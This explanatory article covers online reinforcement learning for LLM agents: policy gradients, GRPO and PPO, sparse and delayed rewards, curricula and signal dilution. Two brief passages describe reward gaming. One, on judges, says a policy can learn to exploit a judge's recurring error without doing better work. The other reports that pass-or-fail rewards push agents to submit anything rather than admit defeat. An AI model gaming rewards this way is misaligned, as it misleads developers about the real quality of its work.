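# Training LLM agents with online reinforcement learning: sparse, delayed rewards and inconsistent LLM judges

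## How an LLM agent is trained from its own attempts

Online reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts at a task. The model tries the task, something scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the behavior that led to good results more likely. Developers apply this method to LLM agents, which are large language models that act over a series of steps in an environment such as a web browser, a code repository or a game.

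The usual reward for an agent is a single success-or-failure signal at the end of the task. Successes are rare on hard tasks, and the signal doesn't show which steps mattered. Developers can have a second language model score the individual steps, but its scores vary even when the work is the same. Zhang's (2026) survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* counted 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026 on methods for tracing a final reward back to the actions that earned it.

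### The agent's loop

An agent works in a loop. The environment supplies an observation, the model writes a response that contains an action, and the software around the model carries out the action. The environment then returns the next observation. A step, which many papers call a "turn", is one response and the observation that follows it. An attempt is one complete run at a task; papers also call it a "trajectory", "rollout" or "episode".

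Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a coding agent of this kind. Each task begins with a bug report from GitHub and an isolated copy of the software. At every step the model writes its reasoning and exactly one command, and the environment returns the command's output. A "submit" command ends the attempt. In a simple demonstration, the bug is in a script that should print the first ten prime numbers. The agent creates a file, pastes in the script and runs it, and the output wrongly includes 4, 6, 8 and 9. The agent then corrects the upper limit of a loop, runs the script again, gets the right list and submits, taking six steps in all. The real tasks are harder to navigate, though the fix may be tiny. In one, the chemistry library DeepChem kept reporting a dataset's old size after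 part of the data had changed, and the reference solution adds one line.

The agent sees only its own past actions and the environment's replies, not the environment's whole state, so it must spend steps listing or opening files to learn more. When a model writes a single answer to a question, each new piece of text extends the old text in a predictable way. Wolfe's *Agentic RL*, a practical overview of the field, notes that an agent's action can also change files or databases outside the text, and that the reply may differ from one run to the next. Each attempt therefore needs its own isolated copy of the environment, so that parallel attempts at the same task don't overwrite each other's work.

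The policy is the model in training, seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, based on the history so far. A language model writes an action one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the action's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

### What "online" means

In each round of training, the policy makes several attempts at each task in a batch, and an algorithm then uses the scored attempts to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The changed policy makes the next batch of attempts. The training is called "online" because the current policy generates the data it learns from. The alternative is to train on a fixed collection of attempts, perhaps from a stronger model, but that collection doesn't change as the policy does. It may be full of mistakes that the policy no longer makes and contain none of its new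 ones.

In practice, training can be more or less online, depending on how much the model has changed since it generated the attempts. Golubev and colleagues stopped generating attempts while they updated the model, but they made two to eight weight updates from each batch, so the later updates used slightly stale data. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a system that generates attempts and trains on them at the same time. This keeps expensive hardware from sitting idle while the slowest attempt finishes, but it increases the lag between the policy that generated the attempts and the policy being trained.

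Training can suffer when the attempts don't come from the policy that the update rule assumes. Midway through one run, Golubev and colleagues upgraded the software that generated the attempts, and the new version excluded unlikely tokens from the model's output by default. Test scores rose at first, then fell after 5 to 10 rounds of training. The researchers think the mismatch biased the updates and caused the drop. Performance recovered once they restored the original sampling.

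### The policy gradient

Most algorithms for training agents are based on the policy gradient. For each action in the recorded attempts, they compare the outcome with what was expected at that point. The difference is called the advantage. If the outcome was better than expected, they make the action more likely in that situation, and if it was worse, less likely. The size of the change should be proportional to the size of the advantage.

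Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights, $J(\theta)$ for the average reward that the policy earns, $h_t$ for the history at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action taken there and $A_t$ for its advantage. In the form that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Uncertainty*, use for agents (they write the situation as a state rather than a history), the rule is:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

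Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability the policy gave the action, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the direction of weight change that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The formula multiplies each direction by the advantage, sums the results over the steps of an attempt and averages over attempts. A positive advantage pushes the weights toward making the action more likely, and a negative one pushes them toward making it less likely.

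The probability of a whole attempt is the product of the policy's and the environment's probabilities at each step. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on the policy's weights. The algorithm can therefore improve an agent using only its attempts and their rewards, without a model of how a compiler or a website behaves.

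If training used raw rewards of 1 and 0, it would reinforce every action in a successful attempt, and failed attempts would have no effect. The advantage subtracts the expected result from the reward, which makes the actions that led to a failure less likely and the updates less erratic.

### Two ways to estimate the advantage

To compute an advantage, an algorithm needs an estimate of the expected result. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the company DeepSeek developed for mathematical problems, gets it by repetition. The policy attempts the same task several times, and the average reward of this group serves as the expectation. For attempt $i$ with reward $R_i$:

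$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

$G$ is the number of attempts in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

Suppose a coding agent makes 8 attempts at a task, each 40 steps long. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if the repaired software passes its tests and 0 if not. If one attempt succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. The successful attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about +2.65, and each failed attempt gets about −0.38. GRPO applies an attempt's advantage to all of its steps, so a step spent working on the wrong file gets +2.65 if the attempt succeeded, and a step that found the bug gets −0.38 if the attempt failed. The update covers 320 steps with only two distinct values. If all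 8 attempts had failed, every advantage would have been zero and the group would have provided no training signal.

*OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact figures depend on the convention used for the standard deviation. The numbers above use the population standard deviation, which divides by 8 when averaging the squared deviations. The sample version divides by 7 and gives +2.47 and −0.35.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much different tasks count. When 4 of 8 attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. When only one of 8 succeeds, that success gets more than twice as large an advantage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias toward tasks on which nearly all attempts end the same way. Some researchers drop the division for that reason. With one success in 8, the values would then be +0.875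 and −0.125. However, this gives less weight to hard tasks with a few successes among many failures, which may be the tasks the agent can learn the most from.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) usually estimates the expected result with a critic, a second trained model that predicts the final reward from a given point in an attempt. A critic can give different steps different advantages. If its prediction jumps from 0.2 to 0.6 after the agent opens the right file, that step can receive credit long before the tests run. But the critic is often about as large as the policy, and it must learn its predictions from the same scarce final rewards.

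PPO also limits how far one batch of data can move the policy, and GRPO kept this limit unchanged. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced PPO, bases the limit on the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. Once the ratio leaves a set range in the direction the advantage favors, moving it further does not increase the objective. Golubev and colleagues set the range at 0.8 to 1.3 for each token in the first stage of their training.

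Neither PPO nor GRPO has proved better overall. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) compared them on four small environments. PPO was more stable on a simple gambling task and on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, while GRPO was more stable on Frozen Lake, a game whose random slips make the final reward hard to predict. Both worked on a simulated shop. The models were small and the attempts ran to at most 5 steps, so the comparison is weak evidence about long tasks. Wolfe reports that GRPO remains the most common choice but that some developers, including those of the coding model GLM-5.2, have moved back to PPO for long tasks. The GLM-5.2 developers had to split their longest attempts into pieces, so attempts at the same task varied in their number of pieces, and the pieces varied widely in length. They preferred PPO's critic to GRPO's comparisons within such a group.

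### Sparse rewards and delayed rewards

Sparse and delayed rewards are separate problems, though papers on agents often mention them together. A reward is sparse if it is rarely above zero, and delayed if it arrives many steps after the actions that earned it.

Sparse rewards and delayed rewards can occur separately. If the coding agent solved half of its tasks, its rewards would no longer be rare, but they would still arrive only after step 40. A model that guesses a password in one step receives its reward immediately, but that reward is almost always zero. More attempts or easier tasks help with sparsity because they produce some successes to learn from. They do not shorten the delay or solve the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which of the 40 steps deserved the reward.

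The literature uses "sparse" more loosely. Wang, Liu and colleagues, for example, call a reward sparse when it is zero at every step but the last. By that definition, nearly every agent with a single final test has a sparse reward, even one that usually succeeds.

### From preferences to answers to agents

Delay was a minor concern when developers first applied reinforcement learning to language models at scale. In 2022 and 2023 the main use was training on human preferences: people compared responses, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and PPO trained the language model to score well. In Zhang's account a typical response had about 500 tokens. Training for reasoning followed, with a reward for a correct final answer to a mathematical or programming problem. DeepSeek-R1, the best-known early example, used GRPO. These answers could exceed 30,000 tokens, but they were still single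 responses with no environment replying along the way. Work on agents, which began to spread in 2024, added the environment and many more decisions. Zhang gives these typical lengths:

| Task | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1 | 10,000–30,000+ |
| Simulated household and shopping tasks (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
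| Web navigation (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench) | 20–100+ | 100,000–500,000+ |
| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

In one software-repair setup that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 steps and 131,000 tokens per attempt. The number of steps depends heavily on the model and the software around it. With *SWE-agent* (2024), an early system, GPT-4 needed about 15 steps on average for the SWE-bench tasks it solved. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the median attempt on SWE-bench took 39 to 42 steps for a model with 30 billion weights and 70 to 74 for one with 550 billion. The 40 steps of the running example are therefore ordinary for software repair. Some coding work takes far more steps. One session in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), where a user kept sending corrections, ran to over 1,000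 agent steps. The makers of GLM-5.2 are aiming for jobs of thousands of steps, according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*. Zhang found that credit assignment methods had mostly been tested on shorter attempts, of 5 to 30 steps.

### Outcome rewards, step rewards and judges

An outcome reward is a single reward at the end of an attempt, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. It is reliable when a program can check the result, though not free of error. Golubev and colleagues ran the tests for each task 50 times and discarded tasks whose results changed between runs. Training on such a reward can improve an agent substantially. Their agent solved 11% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified before training and 20% after imitating its own successful attempts, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 39%. Their reward also included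 a penalty for long attempts, severe enough in the first stage that a success at the 40-step limit earned no more than a quick failure. They still name credit assignment as a fundamental remaining challenge, since spreading one value over thousands of tokens makes updates noisy and inefficient. They also observed that a pass-or-fail reward encourages the agent to submit something no matter what, because admitting defeat earns nothing.

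A step reward, or "process reward", goes to an individual step. For a coding agent, it might depend on how many tests now pass or how many compiler errors remain. The agent could receive credit at step 12 for fixing part of the bug, even if the attempt failed at step 40. Many steps have no such automatic check. A line of algebra can be judged as soon as the model writes it, but the value of a web search depends on what it returns, and sometimes on what the agent does with the results 20 steps later.

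For those steps, developers can use a judge, a language model prompted to score or compare an agent's work. It might receive the task, the history and the latest step, and return a score from 1 to 10 with a short explanation. A judge needs no training of its own and can assess a plan or a search query that no test covers. However, its scores enter the same formulas as any other reward, so the policy also learns from its errors. If a judge gives the same step a 6 once and an 8 the next time, the difference is judge noise, which is variation that reflects no difference in the quality of the work. An error that recurs whenever the agent writes in a certain way is more dangerous, because the policy can learn to write that way and earn reward without doing better work.

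## Checking that the agent succeeds often enough to learn

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Better credit assignment can't help, because there is no reward to divide among the steps. So the first thing to check is how often the agent succeeds.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on training language models, describes a run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 rounds of training. The task was too hard for the model, so every attempt in every group failed, even though the code had no bug. The remedies were an easier task, a gradual increase in difficulty, and a test before training that samples some groups and checks for differences in reward.

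### How often a group carries no signal

Suppose the coding agent needs 40 steps, each step goes right with probability 0.9, and one wrong step ruins the attempt. The probability of success is then $p = 0.9^{40}$, or about 1.5%. A group of $G$ independent attempts contains no success with probability $(1-p)^G$. Groups in which every attempt succeeds are just as empty, since their rewards are also identical, and they occur with probability $p^G$. Together:

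$$P(\text{no signal}) = (1-p)^G + p^G$$

For 40 steps and groups of 8, this gives:

| Reliability of each step | Attempts that succeed | Groups with no success | Groups with only successes | Groups with a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.5% | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 13% | 33% | 0% | 67% |
| 0.98 | 45% | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 67% | 0% | 4% | 96% |
| 0.999 | 96% | 0% | 73% | 27% |

*DRIFT* (2026) sets a working standard that at least 80% of groups should contain both successes and failures. With groups of 8, that requires a success rate between about 0.18 and 0.82. If a task has 40 steps and all of them must go right, each step would have to succeed between 95.8% and 99.5% of the time.

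The calculation is only a guide. Real success rates can be higher because agents can recover from mistakes, or lower because errors can compound faster than independent errors would. *H1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) chained school mathematics problems so that each problem after the first needed the previous answer. The model solved 83% of single problems but only 35% of chains of two, compared with the 69% expected if errors were independent.

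An average success rate can also mislead. *When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 3,200 software-repair tasks by difficulty. Before training, an 8-billion-weight model solved 99.4% of the 342 easy tasks, 0.5% of the 1,087 medium ones and 0.2% of the 1,771 hard ones, or about 11% overall. If every task had that 11% success rate, about 40% of groups of 8 attempts would carry no signal. With the actual split, the figure is about 97%. A developer should therefore measure success on each task separately, with enough attempts, because even 100 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of nearly 3%.

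The balance also changes during training. *DAPO* (2025) reports that the share of tasks solved on every attempt rose steadily. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) trained agents to operate phone screens and found that groups with identical rewards persisted throughout training and tended to become more common. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between the share of tasks with no correct attempt and a model's relative performance. This doesn't show that such tasks cause worse performance, since a weaker model also fails more tasks on every attempt.

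### How the success rate determines the batch size

Even when some groups contain a success, the update may be too noisy to help. Motwani and colleagues derived how this noise depends on the success rate. In their model, a task is a chain of $h$ steps that must all go right. Let $q_k$ be the probability that step $k$ goes right if the earlier steps did. The probability of completing the chain is $s_h = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_h$. The reward is 1 for a complete chain and 0 otherwise, and the advantage is the reward minus its average, $s_h$. Each $q_k$ depends on a separate set of weights, $\theta_k$.

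The signal is the average update to $\theta_k$, which is the gradient of $s_h$. Only $q_k$ depends on $\theta_k$, so the gradient equals $(s_h/q_k)\nabla q_k$ and is proportional to the success rate.

The noise is the variance of that update. When success is rare, a failure has an advantage of $-s_h$, which is close to zero, so nearly all the variance comes from the occasional success. A success occurs with probability $s_h$ and contributes about $\nabla q_k/q_k$. Averaging over $N$ attempts divides the variance by $N$, which leaves approximately $s_h\|\nabla q_k\|^2/(N q_k^2)$. Dividing the squared signal by the variance gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

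$$\text{SNR} \approx \frac{(s_h/q_k)^2\,\|\nabla q_k\|^2}{s_h\|\nabla q_k\|^2/(N q_k^2)} = N s_h$$

The ratio is the number of attempts times the success rate, or simply the expected number of successes in the batch. Motwani and colleagues also show that, with a well-chosen update size, a ratio of 1 guarantees half the improvement that a noise-free update would guarantee. In the 40-step example, that takes about 68 attempts at a reliability of 0.9 per step, and about 8 at 0.95. If the task grows to 80 steps, the numbers rise to about 4,600 and 61. The required batch grows exponentially with length, and the noise-free improvement itself shrinks with the square of the success rate. (Longer attempts can also add noise when the success rate stays the same.)

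The derivation assumes that the later skills share no weights, which is unrealistic for a neural network. Its main lesson is still useful because a developer can estimate whether a batch is large enough from the number of successes it is likely to contain.

### Warm starts

The usual first remedy is to train the model on successful attempts with supervised learning before reinforcement learning begins. These attempts can come from people, a stronger model, or the model itself, as with Golubev and colleagues' coding agent. Using the model's own attempts requires that it already succeed sometimes.

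Hou and colleagues tested the value of a warm start on software repair (SWE-bench Verified) and on research questions that require repeated searching (BrowseComp-Plus). A model with 122 billion weights made one attempt at each training task, and the smaller models learned to imitate the successful ones. The results, in percent of tasks solved, were:

| Training | Qwen3-8B, repair | Qwen3-8B, research | Qwen3.5-9B, repair | Qwen3.5-9B, research |
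|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 16.4 | 53.2 | 42.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 15.9 | 20.2 | 58.4 | 46.2 |
| Imitation only | 21.5 | 24.2 | 57.9 | 48.2 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 24.4 | 26.7 | 59.9 | 49.4 |

The warm start added 8.5 points on repair for the weaker model but only 1.5 for the stronger one, which already solved half the tasks. Each method had the same tasks but not the same amount of computation, and generating a complete attempt for every task used the most computation.

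A warm start doesn't change the later mix of tasks, but the demonstrations favor easier tasks because tasks that the stronger model fails yield no examples. On repair tasks where every attempt in the 8-billion-parameter model's group had failed, the larger model succeeded in about 55% of its attempts. Demonstrations also contain few of the situations that the smaller model's mistakes create.

### Discarding uniform groups

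If some groups have a signal, the algorithm can drop the rest. *DAPO* does this with "dynamic sampling", which discards every group in which all attempts succeeded or all failed, and keeps sampling tasks until the batch is full. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes this as keeping a group only if the standard deviation of its rewards is above zero. Because the discarded groups would have had no effect on the policy gradient, the benefit comes from the groups that replace them.

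*DAPO* made several improvements to GRPO. The last, dynamic sampling, raised the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42% to 50%, while each of the earlier ones had added between 1 and 6 points. *RAGEN* trained agents only on the tasks whose rewards had the widest spread. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping 75% of the tasks delayed the collapse of training from round 100 to round 140, and keeping 50% prevented it. The benefit with GRPO was modest.

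Dynamic sampling doesn't always help. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy on reasoning problems peaked after about 75 rounds, and dynamic sampling then held back further improvement while substantially increasing the computation required.

The number of extra attempts depends on the success rate. At 1.5%, only about one in nine groups of 8 attempts contains a success, so the agent must make about 71 attempts, or 2,850 steps, for each group that the algorithm keeps. At 13%, it needs only 12 attempts. *DAPO* argues that the extra sampling need not slow training much, since a batch usually waits for its longest responses anyway. For agents, however, each extra attempt also needs its own copy of the environment. *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that this filter acts only after the attempts are complete. It instead uses partly finished attempts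 to predict which groups will have the same reward for every attempt. An earlier method, GRESO, makes this prediction from a task's past results.

Filtering moves training toward tasks of medium difficulty. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes it because the hardest tasks, from which the agent has the most to learn, are the most likely to produce empty groups and be dropped.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) concludes that filtering teaches the model to avoid the failures it has seen, not to repeat its rare successes. A success on a hard task almost always shares its group with a failure, so filtering barely changes the average advantage of a success. But the filter removes most failures on that task, and those that remain all have negative advantages. In the 1.5% example, filtering makes the average advantage of a failure about ten times as negative. The paper may overstate the imbalance,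 since the positive and negative advantages in each remaining group still add up to zero.

### Larger groups

Larger groups are more likely to contain at least one success on a hard task. At a success rate of 1.5%, 89% of groups of 8 attempts contain none, compared with 39% of groups of 64. Reducing that share to 20% would take about 108 attempts per task, or 12 at a success rate of 13%.

Larger groups don't produce more successes per attempt. At a 1.5% success rate, 64 attempts yield about one success on average, whether the agent makes 8 attempts at each of 8 tasks or 64 at a single task. If the number of attempts per batch is fixed, larger groups mean fewer tasks in each batch.

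Wang and colleagues measured this trade-off by training on Sokoban with a fixed batch size and testing on related games. The agent solved 18.0% of Frozen Lake tasks after training with 32 attempts per task, 21.5% with 4, and 12.5% with 1 or 2. Each test used 256 tasks, so the difference between 32 and 4 attempts could easily be chance, but the drop below 4 is less likely to be. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) found that changing the number of tasks and attempts, for example from 8 tasks with 8 attempts each to 32 tasks with 4 each, can change which method of selecting tasks appears better, so results from a single combination are weak evidence for any such method.

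*Reinforce-Ada* compromises by making extra attempts only at hard tasks. This keeps hard tasks that DAPO's filter would probably discard, but a few very hard ones can use up much of the budget.

### Ordering tasks by length

A developer can use a curriculum, starting with short tasks and lengthening them as the agent improves, instead of running more attempts at long tasks. In Motwani and colleagues' model, this reduces the required batch size from exponential in the task's length to roughly proportional to it. By the time training reaches length $h$, the earlier steps are reliable, so the success rate depends mainly on the new step. Rewarding every correct step would scale the same way, which is one reason to look for step rewards.

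They tested the idea on a model with 3 billion weights, using chains of one to five school mathematics problems and rewarding only the final answer. Each length received 200 training updates, and the alternatives used the same amount of computation. These are the percentages solved at each length:

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
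| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| All lengths mixed | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gradually longer chains | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

The curriculum nearly tripled accuracy on the two longest chains. It also raised accuracy on chains of eight problems, longer than any in training, from 0 to 2.2%. Training only on the longest chains failed there, as the theory predicts. The poor result for mixed lengths is more surprising, because the theory predicts that mixing slows training by a factor of about the maximum length, not that it leaves the model worse than before. The experiment used single responses to mathematics problems, so it doesn't test an environment that reacts to the agent.

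A curriculum needs tasks of graded length, and real agent tasks don't always come that way. It also shifts the mix toward short tasks early on. Long examples can remain scarce. A model trained on 175, 100, 75 and 50 examples of lengths one to four roughly matched one trained on 100 of each, but it needed about 24% more training tokens.

### Starting near the goal

A developer who has records of successful attempts can shorten a long task without replacing it. The agent starts a few steps before the end of a successful attempt, and once it finishes reliably from there, the developer moves the starting point earlier. In the 40-step example, an agent with a reliability of 0.9 per step has a 73% chance of success from 3 steps away. From there, 92% of its groups of 8 provide a training signal, compared with 11% from the original start.

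*Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used such a reverse curriculum on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) and shopping tasks (WebShop). The starting point moved back 3 steps whenever the agent's success rate passed 60% on household tasks or 78% on shopping tasks. Once the agent could solve most tasks from their original starts, a second stage trained it on situations it reached by itself. Throughout, the method gave separate credit for reaching a promising situation and for finishing the task from there.

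With a 1.5-billion-weight model, the method solved 90.1% of household tasks and 80.2% of shopping tasks, compared with 72.8% and 56.8% for GRPO. With a 7-billion-weight model, it solved 96.1% and 82.6%, compared with 77.6% and 66.1%. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the GRPO figures come from an earlier paper, and Du and colleagues measured the variation in their own results by testing one trained model repeatedly, not by repeating the training.

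In their ablation on shopping tasks, the reverse curriculum alone reached 68.8%, and adding the second stage raised this to 74.7%. Using separate credit in the reverse stage raised it to 76.6%, and using it in both stages raised it to 80.2%.

A reverse curriculum keeps the same tasks but changes which parts of them the agent practices. At first the agent sees only the endings of the known solutions. Late in the reverse stage, each group of 8 attempts led to an average of 2.2 distinct situations a few steps later, and in 46% of groups all 8 led to the same one. The average rose to 6.7 early in the second stage, which suggests that the second stage is important for agents that will stray from the reference path. The method also requires an environment that can restart from the middle of a task. A developer can save and restore a code repository, but a live website may not allow this.

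### When the policy never takes a needed action

These calculations assume that success is possible. If the agent takes one necessary action only 1 time in 10,000, and each of the other 39 steps goes right 95% of the time, it would need about 74,000 attempts per success. At that rate, larger groups and resampling won't produce enough successes to learn from. A reverse curriculum works until the starting point moves back past the rare action, and then it stalls.

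Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied this situation using a puzzle in which a model with 1.5 billion weights had to find a path through a network with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never succeeded, even with methods that gave finer credit to intermediate steps or encouraged more varied answers. For one of these methods, the researchers added a helper model that could solve about 65% of the puzzles. About half of the step advantages were then nonzero, but the policy still didn't improve, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters. Nonzero advantages are therefore not enough unless they push the policy toward something it can learn.

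Mixing in an equal number of easier puzzles, with five branches of five nodes, did eventually let the model solve the original task. But the easier puzzles had to exercise the missing skill. When they had two branches of five nodes, the model learned to check only two branches. When they had five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer without ever backtracking. In both cases it solved the easy puzzles and none of the hard ones.

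Another option is to find differences among the failures. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that early in training, agents mostly repeated actions that changed little. When a whole group of attempts fails, the paper's method favors those in which a larger share of steps led to something new. This improved results on household and shopping tasks, especially hard ones. But when failed attempts were resumed from where they had ended, those in which the agent had seen more were not significantly more likely to succeed. The score encourages exploration but does not measure progress. A judge could try to measure progress, but in an all-failed group no real reward would offset its errors.

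If the policy never takes the action, something else has to supply it. Hou and colleagues had the larger model choose a point in a failed attempt and write three short alternatives from there. The policy then tried to finish the task three times from each alternative, and learned to imitate the ones that led to success. In one repair of the data-processing library Dask, the three alternatives led to 0, 1 and 3 successes. Training excluded the first and gave the other two weights of 0.12 and 0.88.

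The method solved 25.7% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks with the 8-billion-parameter model, slightly more than the 24.4% from a full warm start followed by reinforcement learning, and it used the larger model less. On the hard training tasks, it raised the success rate from 0.2% to 15.4%, compared with 6.4% for GRPO alone.

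## Why one late reward gives a noisy update

Even when some attempts at a task succeed and others fail, GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. This pushes the policy in the right direction on average, but the update is noisy because steps that had no effect on the outcome add random changes to the weights.

### Why the average update is still correct

Let $u_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ be the direction of weight change that makes the action at step $t$ more likely. For an attempt with advantage $A$ and $T$ steps, the update is:

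$$\hat g = A \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t$$

The direction $u_t$ averages to zero over the actions the policy might have taken, because their probabilities always add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}[u_t \mid h_t] = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h_t) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h_t) = 0$$

Suppose the choice at step $t$ has no effect on the outcome. Given the history, $A$ and $u_t$ are then independent, and the average of their product is the product of their averages:

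$$\mathbb{E}[A\,u_t \mid h_t] = \mathbb{E}[A \mid h_t]\;\mathbb{E}[u_t \mid h_t] = 0$$

If the choice at a step doesn't affect the reward, the step contributes nothing to the update on average. If it does, $A$ tends to be higher after good actions than after bad ones, so the step's average contribution favors the good ones. Perfect credit for each step would give the same average direction. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the size of a task's average update, but with a pass-or-fail reward it doesn't change the direction.

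### Where the noise comes from

A step that contributes zero to the update on average still contributes something in each attempt. The variance of its contribution is $\mathbb{E}[A^2\|u_t\|^2]$, which is above zero whenever the policy gives more than one action a nonzero probability. The contributions of different irrelevant steps are uncorrelated, so their variances add.

A simplified agent chooses between two equally likely options at each of 40 steps. Raising a single weight makes the first option more likely at every step, so $u_t$ is +0.5 if the agent picks the first option and −0.5 if it picks the second. Only one step affects the outcome, and the first option there leads to success while the second leads to failure. Half of the attempts succeed, and the advantage is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure.

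The step that matters always contributes +0.5, since a success multiplies +1 by +0.5 and a failure multiplies −1 by −0.5. Each of the other 39 steps contributes +0.5 or −0.5 at random, with a variance of 0.25. The total signal is therefore 0.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{39 \times 0.25}$, or about 3.1. Reducing the noise to the size of the signal requires averaging over 39 attempts, whereas one attempt would be enough if only the step that matters received credit.

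This example depends on the steps sharing a weight. If each step had its own weights, updates from the irrelevant steps wouldn't disturb the weights used by the relevant ones. Neural networks share weights across steps, so the weights that choose between two test commands also help decide which file to edit.

### Decision density

In *Drowning in Routine*, Pernot and Retault (2026) call this effect signal dilution and work out how large it can get. They define a step as routine if every action the policy might take leads to the same distribution of final rewards, and as critical otherwise. For a coding agent, deciding whether the bug is in the parser or the optimizer is critical. Once the agent has decided to look at the test failures, it makes little difference whether it runs the whole test suite or only the failing test, or opens a saved log. The decision density $\rho$ is the expected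 number of critical steps divided by the total number of steps.

They compare GRPO's attempt-level credit with step-level credit from a perfect critic, which gives every routine step an advantage of exactly zero. Their signal-to-noise ratio is the size of the average update divided by its standard deviation, without a square. If the number of critical steps stays fixed while routine steps are added, the result is:

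$$\frac{\text{SNR}_{\text{step}}}{\text{SNR}_{\text{attempt}}} = \Theta\!\left(\rho^{-1/2}\right)$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means that the two sides grow at the same rate, up to constant factors.

Suppose 4 of the coding agent's 40 steps are critical, so that $\rho = 0.1$, and each step adds the same variance $v$ to the attempt-level update. The total variance is $40v$. Perfect step-level credit removes the variance from the 36 routine steps, leaving $4v$, without changing the average update. The ratio of the average update to its standard deviation therefore improves by a factor of $\sqrt{40/4}$, or about 3.2. Averaging over $N$ attempts reduces the standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, so attempt-level credit would need 10 times as many attempts to reach the same ratio.

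A long task doesn't necessarily have this problem. If all 40 steps are critical, there are no routine steps to dilute the signal, and a critic may not be worth using. A 10-step task with one critical step has the same proportion of critical steps as the 40-step task with four.

The formula is best read as an upper bound, partly because real steps are rarely completely routine. If the policy almost always takes the same action at routine steps, $u_t$ is close to zero there and adds little noise. This becomes more common late in training, as the policy becomes more deterministic. The benefit of step-level credit also shrinks when many groups contain only attempts with the same reward, because the attempt-level advantages in those groups are already zero.

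### A controlled test

Pernot and Retault tested the formula in a small artificial environment called Diluted Doors. The agent makes four critical choices, each among four doors, only one of which is correct. Between these choices it takes routine steps, each with four equivalent paths. The reward comes at the end and equals the share of doors chosen correctly, so a random policy earns 0.25 on average. The reward is therefore late but not rare, which separates delay from sparsity. The number of routine steps per door ranged from 0 to 50. The policy was a transformer with about 30,000 weights.

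At the start of training, the ratio between the two methods followed the predicted curve almost exactly, with a fitted exponent of −0.508 compared with the predicted −0.5 ($R^2 = 0.999$). Step-level credit had 2.3 times the signal-to-noise ratio of attempt-level credit when every step was critical, and 17.4 times when only one step in 51 was. It had an advantage even when every step was critical because it also keeps luck at one door from affecting the credit for another. At a density of 0.1, the ratio in this environment would be between 7 and 8, and dilution alone accounts for a factor of 3.2.

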